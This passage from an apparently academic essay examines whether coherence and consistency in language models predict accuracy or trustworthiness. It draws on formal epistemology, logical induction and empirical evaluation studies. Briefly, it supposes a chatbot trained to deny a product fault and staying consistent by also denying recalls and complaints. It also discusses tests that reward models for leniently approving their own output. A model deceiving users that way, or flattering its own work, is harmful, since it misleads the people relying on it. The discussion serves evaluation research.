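The sure loss is less sensitive to direction, since a straight move towards any coherent set reduces it, as the last two rows show. Suppose r is the coherent set nearest to p, measured by the largest gap between two corresponding credences, and the model moves halfway from p to some other coherent set q. The midpoint of r and q is also coherent, because an average of coherent credences is coherent. This midpoint is at most half as far from the model's new credences as r was from the old ones, so the sure loss has fallen by at least half. De Bona and Staffel showed in 2018 that a single repair can both reduce the sure loss and be certain to improve accuracy, and the move towards p\* is such a repair.

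### Where the guarantee runs out

De Bona and Staffel's theorem compares a model with a repaired version of itself. Evaluators usually want to compare two different models, and neither is likely to lie on the other's path to coherence. Suppose model A assigns credence 0.6 to both a claim and its negation, while model B assigns 0.3 to the claim and 0.75 to its negation. B is less incoherent, because its credences sum to 1.05 and A's sum to 1.2. A's Brier score is 0.52 whether or not the claim is true. B is more accurate than A if the claim is false, with a score of about 0.15, but less accurate if the claim is true, with a score of about 1.05.

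A model's incoherence, measured by this squared distance, equals the largest improvement in its Brier score that switching to other credences would guarantee. That improvement is 0.02 for A and only 0.00125 for B. A consistency score can therefore rank models by how much accuracy each loses avoidably. An evaluator who concludes that B is the better forecaster in any respect must also assume that a smaller avoidable loss is better. This assumption is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it, and it wouldn't imply that B is more accurate overall.

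The guarantee also requires that the model can change all its answers. Suppose the evidence supports 0.5 for a claim, but training has fixed the model's credence at 0.8, and it gives the negation 0.5. Moving to the nearest coherent pair, 0.65 and 0.35, would mean changing both answers. If the first can't change, the model can only become coherent by lowering the second to 0.2, which raises that answer's expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.34. As in Lipsey's economy, one failure can't be fixed, and meeting the remaining condition makes things worse. Similarly, a chatbot trained to deny that a product is faulty would become more consistent but less accurate if it also denied the complaints, the recall and the repairs.

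*Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021) points out another difficulty, which is that an incoherent agent who updates by Bayes' rule can become less coherent, depending on what she learns. Suppose a farmer gives frost tonight a probability of 0.10, frost with a ruined crop 0.06, and frost with a sound crop 0.06. The last two should sum to 0.10, but they sum to 0.12. If there is a frost, she divides each of them by 0.10 and gets 0.6 for a ruined crop and 0.6 for a sound one, which sum to 1.2 instead of 1. She also gives no frost a probability of 0.90, split evenly between a ruined crop and a sound one, so if there is no frost she ends up with 0.5 for each, which is coherent. Whether she is more coherent than a neighbour the next morning therefore depends partly on whether there was a frost.

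Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, accepts Staffel's general strategy but thinks it needs a small change, because resistance to Dutch books is a poor measure of how well credences guide action. If the evidence supports a 90% chance of rain, a forecaster who gives rain 0.9 and no rain 0.2 is a better guide to whether to carry an umbrella than one who gives them 0.1 and 0.9, even though only the first is open to a sure loss.

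Staffel allows that second-best problems could arise if ideals of rationality come from several sources that sometimes conflict. A chatbot's coherence, accuracy and speed may conflict in this way. If they do, making its credences more coherent is an improvement only if it doesn't reduce accuracy or speed too much.

### An ideal that nobody can reach

Even a good measure of how far a reasoner is from an ideal does not explain why that distance matters when no reasoner can reach the ideal. Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can", so a norm applies only to those who can satisfy it. On this view, if no language model can be fully coherent, incoherence in itself is not a fault in any of them. A standard that everyone fails also does not by itself distinguish someone who weighs evidence carefully from a conspiracy theorist.

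The philosopher Jennifer Carr defends the ideal in *Why Ideal Epistemology?* (2022). She argues that people ought to do the best thing open to them, and that what counts as open depends on which circumstances we hold fixed. Suppose a library book is due at six, and at 5:40 its borrower is an hour away. She ought to return it by six. Given where she is, she ought to return it tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true, because only the second holds her location fixed. Similarly, a reasoner ought never to forget any evidence, but one who has forgotten some ought to have credences that fit what she remembers. The ideal norm holds no mental limitations fixed, while the achievable norm holds some.

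Someone who insists on achievable norms can grant all this and still doubt that the ideal is useful. The borrower who is already late needs the rule about fines, and the six o'clock deadline is no help to her. Carr takes a similar objection from the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that a hiker can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing which mountain is the tallest in the world. An evaluator could likewise compare two chatbots without a theory of the perfect one.

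Carr replies that achievable norms depend on choices that could have gone differently. People usually excuse forgetfulness and slow calculation, but not wishful thinking or an inflated opinion of one's own driving. All four are common human limitations that people can somewhat improve, so it is hard to say why the line falls where it does. Similarly, an evaluator might excuse a language model for contradicting something it wrote in another chat but blame it for overlooking the word "not", even though both failures come from how developers built and trained it. Full coherence doesn't depend on where the evaluator draws that line. Carr also argues that if our current conventions help us reach the truth, then less limited reasoners would do better with more demanding conventions, and a reasoner without limits would do best with the ideal norms.

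Carr's reply shows that the ideal has a place in the theory, but it gives little support to a consistency score, because she doesn't claim that the reasoner nearest to the ideal is always the best of the imperfect ones. In one of her examples, a man goes straight from the axioms of arithmetic to the theorem that every whole number is the sum of four squares. The inference is valid, so an ideal reasoner could make it. But by ordinary standards he has made a lucky guess, because other people can't check such leaps and can't safely trust someone who makes them. Ordinary standards can therefore favour a reasoner who is further from the ideal. *Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026), a reply to Carr, argues that results about idealized reasoners need confirmation in other settings before anyone treats them as robust.

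Separating evaluation from advice, as Steinberger did for logic, resolves part of the dispute. In 1996, Lyle Zynda compared coherence to a machinist's specification for a cylinder. She will never make a perfect cylinder on her lathe, but she can use the specification to tell which of two parts is better. Evaluation of this kind doesn't require an achievable standard, but advice does. If a model has a credence of 0.6 in both a claim and its negation, "Be coherent" is poor advice because it permits a move to 0.4 and 0.6. "Subtract 0.1 from each" is good advice, and any program can follow it. With hundreds of connected claims, however, finding the nearest coherent credences may take more computation than the model has, which would make the corresponding advice useless to it.

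### Logical induction

Another response is to change the ideal so that a computer can meet it. The probability axioms require credence 1 in every logical truth, including theorems that nobody has proved. *Settling the Unsettled*, a discussion of Staffel's book, notes that most people would give an unproven theorem a credence of about 0.5, and asks whether that is irrational. *Logical Induction* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to every statement of a formal language, such as arithmetic, and revises them over time.

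*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the standard the reasoner meets by comparing the reasoner to a stock market. Each statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the statement is today's price, at which it will buy or sell the share. Meanwhile, a separate process keeps proving theorems, which gradually settle what some of the shares are worth. The reasoner is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trader with a polynomial-time strategy and a finite tolerance for risk can make unlimited profits from it over time. A strategy is polynomial-time if the work a computer needs to carry it out grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. A finite tolerance for risk means that there is a limit to how much the trader is ever in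 danger of losing.

De Finetti's standard rules out any sure profit, however small it is and however hard the bets are to find. The logical induction criterion allows limited profits, and it does not count strategies that take too long to compute. If a reasoner priced a statement and its negation at 60 cents each forever, a trader could sell it one share of each every day for a sure gain of 20 cents, and his profits would grow without limit. A logical inductor must therefore eventually stop pricing them this way. If it stopped after 1,000 days, the trader would have made $200, which the criterion allows.

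In the long run, the criterion ensures that the prices converge to coherent probabilities. A logical inductor also learns to predict patterns among mathematical statements that an efficient program can generate, often long before it could work out the statements one by one. Where it can find no pattern, it learns to use suitable frequencies. For example, if the digits of π look random to every efficient method, its probability that a very distant digit is a 7 will approach one in ten. It also develops accurate beliefs about its own current probabilities while avoiding the usual paradoxes of self-reference.

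The logical induction criterion doesn't specify how coherent a system must be by any particular date. Over a finite number of days, a trader buys and sells a finite number of shares and gains at most a dollar on each, so his profit is limited. Any finite batch of answers, however incoherent, is therefore compatible with the criterion. For example, a program could price every statement at 60 cents for a billion days, then switch to the logical induction algorithm, and still satisfy it. Logical induction partly answers those who want norms to be achievable, because it shows that a computer can meet a demanding standard without knowing every logical truth at the start. But the criterion doesn't measure how far a system is from the ideal. If two models never changed their prices, and one priced a claim and its negation at 0.6 each while the other priced them at 0.501 each, both would fail, since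 a trader who gains even a fifth of a cent a day can profit without limit.

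## Whether consistent models give more accurate answers

No theorem guarantees that the more consistent of two models is also more accurate, but that could still usually be the case among the models people use. If so, an evaluator without an answer key could use consistency to judge which models and which answers to trust. Researchers test for this link by measuring models' consistency on questions whose answers are already known and comparing the results with the models' accuracy.

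Someone choosing between models needs to know whether the more consistent ones are right more often, while someone who has already chosen a model needs to know whether its consistent answers are right more often than its other answers. Evidence for one of these claims isn't evidence for the other. Suppose model A gives the same answer on every run to 60 of 100 questions and is right on 57 of them. On the other 40, its most frequent answer is right 25 times. Model B gives the same answer on every run to 95 of the questions and is right on 65 of them. On the other five, its most frequent answer is right once. Both models are right more often on the questions they answer consistently. Model A is right on 95% of those and about 63% of the rest, and model B is right on 68% and 20%. But model B, which is more consistent, gets only 66 questions right in total, while model A gets 82.

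### Consistency and accuracy among forecasters

Paleka and colleagues compared models by the consistency and accuracy of their forecasts. They used eight language models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three sizes of Llama 3.1. They also varied whether the prompt included an instruction to reason step by step, and counted each combination of model and prompt as a separate forecaster. They took 242 questions from the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold, and generated another 1,000 from news articles. All the questions were about events after the models' training data ended, but the outcomes were known by September 2024, so they could measure each forecaster's accuracy with a Brier score.

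They then built groups of logically related questions and gave each forecaster about 500 groups per check, except o1-preview, which got only 50 because it was expensive to run. A group's violation score is the profit a trader could guarantee by correcting the forecasts.

The table shows how strongly forecasters' average violations correlated with their Brier scores. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 would mean they have no linear relation. Lower is better for both measures, so a positive correlation means more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The paraphrase check measures paraphrase stability, and the others measure probabilistic coherence.

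| Check | What the forecasts must satisfy | Correlation, prediction sites | Correlation, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same forecast | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And–or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
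| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B without A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the weighted average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
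| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two conditional checks predicted forecasters' accuracy well on both sets of questions. The negation check, the simplest of the checks, predicted it reasonably well on only one set. On the other set, the news questions, forecasters with worse negation violations were, if anything, slightly more accurate.

The forecaster who answers 50% to everything may help explain the difference. She fails three checks, "But" and the two conditional ones, and these have the three highest correlations on the news questions. A forecaster can pass the other seven by staying close to 50%, so a good score on them may reflect caution as much as knowledge. The pattern is weaker on the questions from prediction sites, where the correlation for "But" was only 0.20.

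Paleka and colleagues also measured violations a second way. They imagined a forecaster who simulates the future many times and reports how often each event occurs, then calculated how far a model's answers fell outside that forecaster's random error. Consistency and accuracy were correlated under both measures, but the combined correlations were higher under this one, at 0.85 and 0.66.

The small number of forecasters makes all these figures uncertain. With twelve independent forecasters, a correlation of 0.62 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.88, and forecasters that share a model aren't independent. The figure of 0.92 is the highest of ten, so luck probably raised it, although the same check did well on the news questions. Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time. Including them would have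 inflated the correlation.

Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that general ability could explain part of the correlation, because more capable models tend to be both more consistent and better at forecasting. The Brier scores correlated with the models' error rates on the college-level part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, at 0.55 for the prediction sites and 0.38 for the news questions. The correlations for the ten checks combined were only a little higher, at 0.62 and 0.49, so an evaluator choosing among these forecasters could have learned almost as much from an ordinary exam. The conditional check had a clearly stronger correlation than the exam. But a correlation among forecasters doesn't show that making one of them more consistent would make it more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a forecaster's answers to satisfy some of the checks, its accuracy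 didn't reliably improve.

At the time, researchers had only recently begun to claim that language models could rival the human forecasters on sites such as Metaculus. Developers have since released several new generations of models. If these differ less in general ability, the part of the correlation that comes from ability will shrink, and a consistency score will be less useful for choosing between them.

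### Which of a model's answers to trust

General ability can't explain a difference between two answers from the same model. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) looked for such differences in agents, which are language models that can use tools over several steps. The agents answered 200 questions that each required facts from more than one text. They could search for titles, retrieve a text or give a final answer. Mehta ran each of four models ten times on every question and measured repeat agreement in their actions by counting the different sequences of actions in the ten runs. He called a task consistent if there were at most two sequences and inconsistent if there were at least four.

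| Model | Average number of sequences | Accuracy on consistent tasks | Accuracy on inconsistent tasks | Share of errors on consistent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 86.5% | 41.2% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 82.3% | 64.7% | 25% |

All four models were much more accurate on tasks where they behaved consistently. However, checking whether repeated runs agree is less useful for finding errors when a model is more consistent. The last column counts a task as an error when the most common of the ten answers was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely varied its actions, so most of its errors were on tasks where it behaved consistently, and the check would miss them. The same check would catch most of Llama's errors.

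Differences in question difficulty could explain the gap in accuracy. An obscure question may lead an agent to try several searches and make a wrong answer more likely. Mehta therefore sorted the questions by how often the four models got them right. On the 132 easy questions, the gap shrank to 17 percentage points for Gemini, 11 for Llama and 7 for GPT-5, and disappeared for Claude. On the 36 hard ones, it reversed for three of the four models, which were right more often when their actions varied.

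The reversal occurred because Mehta's program had marked some correct answers wrong when they didn't match the answer key exactly, such as "Kelly Osbourne" where the key had "Kelly Lee Osbourne". With a looser scoring rule, all four models were again more accurate on consistent tasks, by 9 to 16 points. These comparisons involve only 9 to 24 tasks on each side, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

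The link between consistency and accuracy remained statistically significant for three models after Mehta controlled for difficulty, but it disappeared for Claude. His control may be too strict, because his measure of a question's difficulty includes whether the model under study got it right. The control also matters less to a user than to a scientist. A user without an answer key can't tell how difficult a question is for the model, so consistency is still useful to her even if it only helps her identify the difficult questions.

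A user can run the agent three times and accept an answer only when all three runs agree. For Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, accuracy was 87–88% on the 54–62% of questions where the runs agreed, compared with 74–82% for a single run on all questions. Taking a majority vote of the three runs, which answers every question, added at most two percentage points. A majority vote can't correct an early mistake that the agent makes on most runs.

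Gemini barely improved with the rule, from 72.2% to 73.4%, even though its gap between consistent and inconsistent tasks was the largest in the table. It often reached the same wrong answer through different actions. This counts as inconsistent in the table, which compares actions, but not under the rule, which compares only final answers.

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, tested a property related to paraphrase stability. They kept the question's wording but put an irrelevant sentence on the same topic before it. For example, they began an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace with a remark that many tourists had visited an ancient castle at the weekend. They compared 30 answers to the original question with 30 answers to versions that had an added sentence. Their score, C3 (cross-contextual consistency), is 1 if the two distributions of answers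 are the same and falls towards 0 as they diverge.

Wu and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well C3 separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so chance gives 0.5. Across 16 models, C3 reached 0.917 on arithmetic problems, compared with 0.861 for repeat agreement, 0.841 for paraphrase stability and only 0.532 for the models' stated confidence. C3 also came first on the other five sets of questions, but its lead over repeat agreement was never more than 0.08. On high-school statistics, it reached just 0.597, not much better than chance. The models kept giving the same wrong answer to many of the statistics questions, and Wu and colleagues suggest that those questions trigger misconceptions the models share.

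In the Llama and Mistral families, C3 was generally a better guide to accuracy for larger models. A plausible reason is that a strong model's answers shift mainly where its knowledge is unreliable, while a weak model's answers also shift for many other reasons, such as confusion about the task.

Mehta also compared repeat agreement with stated confidence and got a similar result. For three models, repeat agreement predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.74, while stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.55. So consistency can be a fairly weak guide to which answers are right and still be better than asking the model how confident it is.

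### Errors that stay the same

In Zhang and colleagues' data on financial questions, the odds of an error were about eight times as high for less consistent answers as for highly consistent ones, even though they found that 60% of the wrong answers were highly consistent.

Both findings hold because the models were usually consistent and usually right. Of 23,170 observations, 20,792 were highly consistent, and 1,213 of these (5.8%) were wrong. Of the 2,378 less consistent ones, 801 (34%) were wrong. Inconsistency therefore strongly predicted error, but it was too rare to account for most of the errors. Discarding the less consistent answers would have reduced the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%.

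How much a user gains from such a filter depends on how hard the questions are. Let e be the share of all answers that are wrong, a the share of wrong answers that are highly consistent, and b the share of right answers that are. Then

share of highly consistent answers that are wrong = ea / (ea + (1 − e)b)

In this study e is 0.087, a is 0.60 and b is 0.93, so 5.8% of the highly consistent answers are wrong. If the questions had been harder and half the answers had been wrong, with the same a and b, that figure would have been 39%. An evaluator without an answer key doesn't know e, so she can't tell which of these situations she is in. Zhang and colleagues recommend that she first measure how many wrong answers pass the filter on a small sample with known answers.

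A stricter consistency filter would hardly have helped, because in 78% of the highly consistent errors the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question. Comparing the two models would have helped less than if their errors were independent. Both were consistently wrong on 159 of 4,264 shared items, while independent errors would have produced about 45. Models that learned from similar text can share a misconception, and their agreement can then be mistaken for evidence that the answer is correct.

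The study has two weaknesses. First, Zhang and colleagues started from only 800 questions and altered each in up to ten ways, so a single misconception can appear many times among the 23,170 observations. Second, the score counts identical answers as consistent, even when the right answer has changed. Most of the alterations, such as rewording a question or reordering its options, test paraphrase stability. But one of the ten negates the question, so a model that repeats its answer fails a test of logical consistency but is still scored as consistent.

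Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026), in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, found an even wider gap between consistency and accuracy. They gave chatbots the eye charts that opticians use for people who can't read, on which every symbol is an E facing left, right, up or down. On each of four charts, all 61 Es faced the same way. They counted a reading of such a chart as consistent if the chatbot gave every E the same label, which is a form of repeat agreement within a single response.

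Gemini in its Fast mode, which answers without lengthy reasoning, was consistent in 96% of these readings, but only 43% of its labels across all the E charts were right. It read the right-facing chart almost perfectly, but correctly labelled only 11.0% of the left-facing symbols, 1.4% of the downward-facing ones and none of the upward-facing ones. Claude in the same mode was consistent every time and right 76.3% of the time overall, but it mislabelled every symbol on the upward-facing chart, mostly as facing down.

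This consistency test was very easy to pass, since a model that forms one impression of the whole page will give every symbol the same label. A harder test, which also needs no answer key, would be to turn the right-facing chart a quarter turn anticlockwise and check that every label changes from "right" to "up". Gemini in Fast mode would have failed, because it never labelled an upward-facing symbol on a uniform chart "up". The result is strong evidence against trusting one easy check, but much weaker evidence against consistency tests in general.

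Wasif and colleagues also tried comparing the chatbots with one another. They took the most common label for each symbol across all the models, modes and operators, and measured how often each model in each mode agreed with it. This came remarkably close to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.998 across the eight combinations. GPT in Fast mode agreed with the consensus 97.2% of the time and was right 97.0% of the time, and for Gemini the figures were 44.2% and 43.0%. (Each combination had contributed to the consensus, which helps it to agree.)

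The consensus worked because the majority was nearly always correct. The chatbots made different mistakes. Claude's wrong answers were mostly "down", while Gemini's and Grok's were mostly "right". On the financial questions, the two models too often made the same mistakes. Agreement between models is good evidence when their errors are independent, but an evaluator without an answer key can't easily check whether they are.

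### When the more consistent models are less accurate

The relationship between consistency and accuracy can even reverse within one study. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested how stable the answers of 34 models were on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each in its original wording and five paraphrases. Models with more stable answers tended to be more accurate among those with 16 billion weights or more (correlation 0.79), but less accurate among smaller models (−0.51).

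Lunardi and colleagues suggest that small models may repeat an answer regardless of the wording because they barely understand the question, but they say this doesn't explain why the models that change their answers least are wrong most often. Their accuracy figures suggest an explanation. Six small models scored almost identically on all six sets of questions, always between 22% and 27%, which is a closer match than random guessing would produce. Most likely, all six picked the same option number every time, in which case their scores only show how often that option was correct. Such a model has perfect paraphrase stability and an accuracy near 25%, the rate for guessing among four options.

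If so, the negative correlation comes largely from models that couldn't do the task at all, and it is weak evidence about how size affects models that can. An evaluator can remove such models without an answer key by checking how often they choose each option. The positive correlation may partly reflect differences between the questions rather than between the models. Lunardi and colleagues plotted each model once for each set of questions, and easier questions tend to produce answers that are both more stable and more accurate.

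*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* covered ten capable models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and a failure to do the task can't explain its results. Its twelve tests measure whether a model's judgment of its own output agrees with the instructions it followed to produce it. This is closest to logical consistency. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" is the right answer, then answers the rewritten question. In another, it gives an example of a concept, then judges whether the example is valid.

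The study compared these scores with how often the models repeated medical mistakes from a catalogue that physicians had checked. The more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes. After adjustment for medical exam scores, the fitted odds of repeating a mistake were about three times as high for a model that always agreed with itself as for one that agreed with itself no more than expected by chance.

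The adjustment makes it unlikely that the consistent models simply knew less medicine. But the comparison covered only ten models, and within each model, consistency on a medical topic didn't predict how often the model made mistakes on that topic. The finding might help a hospital choose between models, but it gives a doctor no reason to distrust a particular answer because the model has been consistent about it.

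The tests may also reward leniency. In many of them, a model counts as consistent if it approves of its earlier output, so a model inclined to say "yes" will score well. The paper acknowledges this problem. One test asks for a correct answer with incomplete reasoning, then measures whether the model endorses it. The link between consistency and mistakes was much weaker without that test. In medicine, approving an incomplete explanation can be a serious fault in itself, for example when the missing part is a warning to go to hospital. A high score on this test may therefore measure leniency, which would explain why it goes with more mistakes.

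These results don't contradict the positive correlation among forecasters. A forecaster who approves of everything would give high probabilities to both a claim and its negation, so she would do badly on the negation check. In the medical study, the same habit would have raised her score. Whether a consistency score favours accurate models depends on whether a model can pass the test through a habit that leads to wrong answers.

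### What accuracy scores miss

An accuracy score can hide a lot of inconsistency. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested how consistently 13 models answered paraphrased questions about facts and mathematics. They turned off random word choice so that differences between answers would come from the wording of the question. Rewording typically changed a model's overall accuracy by no more than five percentage points. But depending on the model and the questions, up to 23% of the questions got a different verdict when the researchers replaced the original answer with the most common result across the paraphrases, and up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases contained conflicting results.

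Accuracy stays level when the gains and losses cancel out. On one set of factual questions, GPT-3.5 was right 52.3% of the time with the original wording and 52.7% of the time by majority vote across the paraphrases, even though the verdict changed on 16.5% of the questions.

Faulty paraphrases could account for some of the conflicts. People who checked a sample of about 1,250 pairs judged that 92–98% of them had exactly the same meaning, depending on the source of the questions. Because a single faulty paraphrase can produce a conflict in a set, such errors could inflate the 47% figure more than the 23% figure.

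Changes in logical form can cause models more trouble than changes in wording. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 families of questions, each with a base question and four reformulations. In one base question, the premises are that if it is raining, the ground is wet, and that it is raining, and the model has to say whether the ground is wet. One reformulation replaces the first premise with its contrapositive, that if the ground is not wet, it is not raining. Others add a double negation, ask the opposite question or switch to the passive voice.

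GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly, but it answered all five questions correctly in only 60.3% of the families. If it had been just as accurate on the reformulations, and its errors had been independent, it would have done so in about 95% of families (0.989⁵). Changes to the logic caused most of the failures. The model passed 98.7% of the time on changes to the passive voice, 84.6% on double negation and 72.4% on the contrapositive.

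Gu and Chen call this figure family consistency, but it measures accuracy on all five versions. A model that gave the same wrong answer to five equivalent questions would be logically consistent and still fail. The distinction hardly affects the result for GPT-5.4-mini, which got the base question right in 98.9% of the families and all five questions right in 60.3%. In the other 38.6%, it got the base question right and at least one reformulation wrong. The answers within each of those families conflict, and an evaluator could have found the conflicts without an answer key.

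The other models contradicted themselves less. GPT-5.4 matched its smaller version on the base questions, at 98.9%, but got 86.6% of the families entirely right. o4-mini, an OpenAI model designed to reason at length, got 96.9% of them entirely right. So two models with the same accuracy on familiar wordings can differ by 26 points when the logical form changes. A lawyer who plans to question a model about the same contract from several angles would learn more from the share of families it gets entirely right than from its accuracy on the base questions.

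More reasoning raised consistency in some cases and lowered it in others. When Gu and Chen set GPT-5.4-mini to reason at length, the share of families it got right rose from 60.3% to 85.4%, though its accuracy on the base questions fell from 98.9% to 96.0%. For GPT-5.4, the share stayed at 86.6% because a rise from 50% to 94% on families with several stacked negations was offset by a fall from 92% to 20% on families about "all" and "some". Lunardi and colleagues had older models take a majority vote over five lines of reasoning. This usually improved accuracy by less than three percentage points and made answers about 7% less consistent across paraphrases. On the eye charts, a longer reasoning mode raised Grok's accuracy from 64.1% to 96.6% but lowered GPT's from 97.0% to 93.3%.

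GPT-5.4 failed on the "all" and "some" questions because it answered "cannot be determined" too often. It gave that answer to 119 of the 250 questions, compared with five when it didn't reason at length, and it was wrong every time. If it had given that answer to all 250, it would have been wrong on every question whose answer in the key was "yes" or "no". But a test that only compared its answers with each other would have found no contradiction, because if a statement can't be settled, neither can its negation.

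## Whether coherent preferences make a system more trustworthy

When a model gives conflicting answers to a question of fact, at least one answer is wrong, but its choices can conflict without any of them being wrong. An assistant that picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea has incoherent preferences, but there may be no fact about which drink is best. The same is true of many weightier questions, such as how a city should divide its spending between parks and libraries. Where there is no true answer, inconsistency can't show that the system got something wrong, so anyone who wants a machine to have coherent preferences needs another reason.

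One reason to put more trust in a system with coherent preferences is that people can exploit incoherent ones, for example with a money pump, but this matters only if the system has something to lose. A more general reason is that coherent preferences make a system easier to predict. If a hospital has watched a scheduling program make 500 choices and one ranking explains them all, the hospital can use that ranking to predict the next choice.

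### Testing purchases

Economists have long tested whether preferences are coherent by looking at what people buy. Suppose an assistant has $10 a week for rice and beans. In the first week rice costs $1 a kilo and beans cost $2, and it buys 2 kilos of rice and 4 of beans. In the second week the prices are swapped, and it buys 4 kilos of rice and 2 of beans. It spends $10 each week, though the other week's order would have cost $8 and left $2 for more food. If the assistant buys what it prefers, then it prefers each order to the other, which is incoherent.

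A purchase is revealed preferred to another if the buyer chose it when the other was affordable. If A is revealed preferred to B and B to C, then A is also revealed preferred to C. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if A is revealed preferred to B, the buyer never chooses B when A costs strictly less. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function that rises with the quantity of each good can explain all of them. Andrews uses this theorem to test spending choices, as he uses de Finetti's to test probabilities.

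Afriat also proposed the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which measures how badly a buyer violates the axiom. It multiplies every budget by a factor e, at most 1, when working out what the buyer could have afforded. The index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, the contradiction remains while the reduced budget is above $8. At exactly $8, the choices are compatible with indifference between the two orders, so the index is 0.8. A buyer who satisfies GARP scores 1.

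The index can miss a violation when two orders cost the same. Suppose rice and beans both cost $1 a kilo, and the assistant buys 3 kilos of rice and 1 of beans, although it could have bought 1 of rice and 3 of beans for the same $4. Later, with beans at $2, it buys the second order for $7 although the first costs $5. This violates GARP, but shrinking the budgets by any amount removes the first comparison, so the index is still 1. Andrews shows that evaluators can avoid the problem by drawing prices at random, because exact ties then almost never occur.

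In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) used the index to test GPT-3.5. The model had 100 points to divide between two goods, and made 25 such decisions at different prices. In one version the goods were meat and tomatoes. In the other three they were two risky assets, money now and money in a month, or money for itself and money for a stranger. Chen and colleagues ran each version 100 times. The average index was above 0.997 in all four, higher than the average for the 347 Americans who did the same tasks.

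A buyer can get such a score without weighing anything. A program that always spends half its points on each good scores exactly 1, because those purchases maximize the product of the two quantities. A program that spends everything on tomatoes also scores 1. Having only two goods also makes the test easier, because any inconsistency then shows up as a conflict between two purchases. The test couldn't have found a cycle through three purchases in which no two conflict.

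GPT-3.5 was less consistent when Chen and colleagues stated the same prices as points per unit instead of units per point. Its consistency score also fell significantly when it had to pick from a list of 11 purchases. A system with a stable utility function would have made the same purchases however the prices were stated, so the model's high score depended partly on the wording. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and its score is mainly of historical interest.

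### Choices between gambles

When outcomes are uncertain, the usual standard is the theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. *STEER* (2024), a set of tests of economic rationality for language models, takes it as the ideal norm. An agent's choices maximize expected utility if they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
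- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when each is combined with the same chance of getting C instead.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested several families of models on these axioms and found that reasoning before answering helped regardless of model size.

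They also tried to induce emotions in the models, either by prompting a model to feel an emotion or by altering its internal activity directly. Both methods lowered compliance with the axioms only modestly, but they could change the models' choices much more. Qwen3-4B, a small model with reasoning switched on, normally gambled when the gamble had a higher expected value than the sure sum. It almost never gambled at any tested value when prompted to feel fear, and prompting it to feel anger made it gamble more, even when the sure sum was worth more.

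Someone who refuses every gamble and someone who maximizes expected value can both have perfectly coherent preferences, but their preferences differ. A high compliance score in each mood therefore doesn't show that a model will make the same choices in both. An evaluator who wants coherence in order to predict what a model will do also has to check that its preferences stay the same when the prompt changes. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen that found a similar weakness in spending choices, where giving a model a specialist role, such as biotechnology expert, substantially reduced its compliance with GARP.

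### Utility functions in larger models

The best-known evidence that language models have coherent preferences comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They gave 23 models pairs of these outcomes and asked which one the model would prefer, in both orders and usually ten times each.

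To summarize the answers, they assumed that a model's utility for each outcome varies around an average μ with variance σ². The probability that it picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

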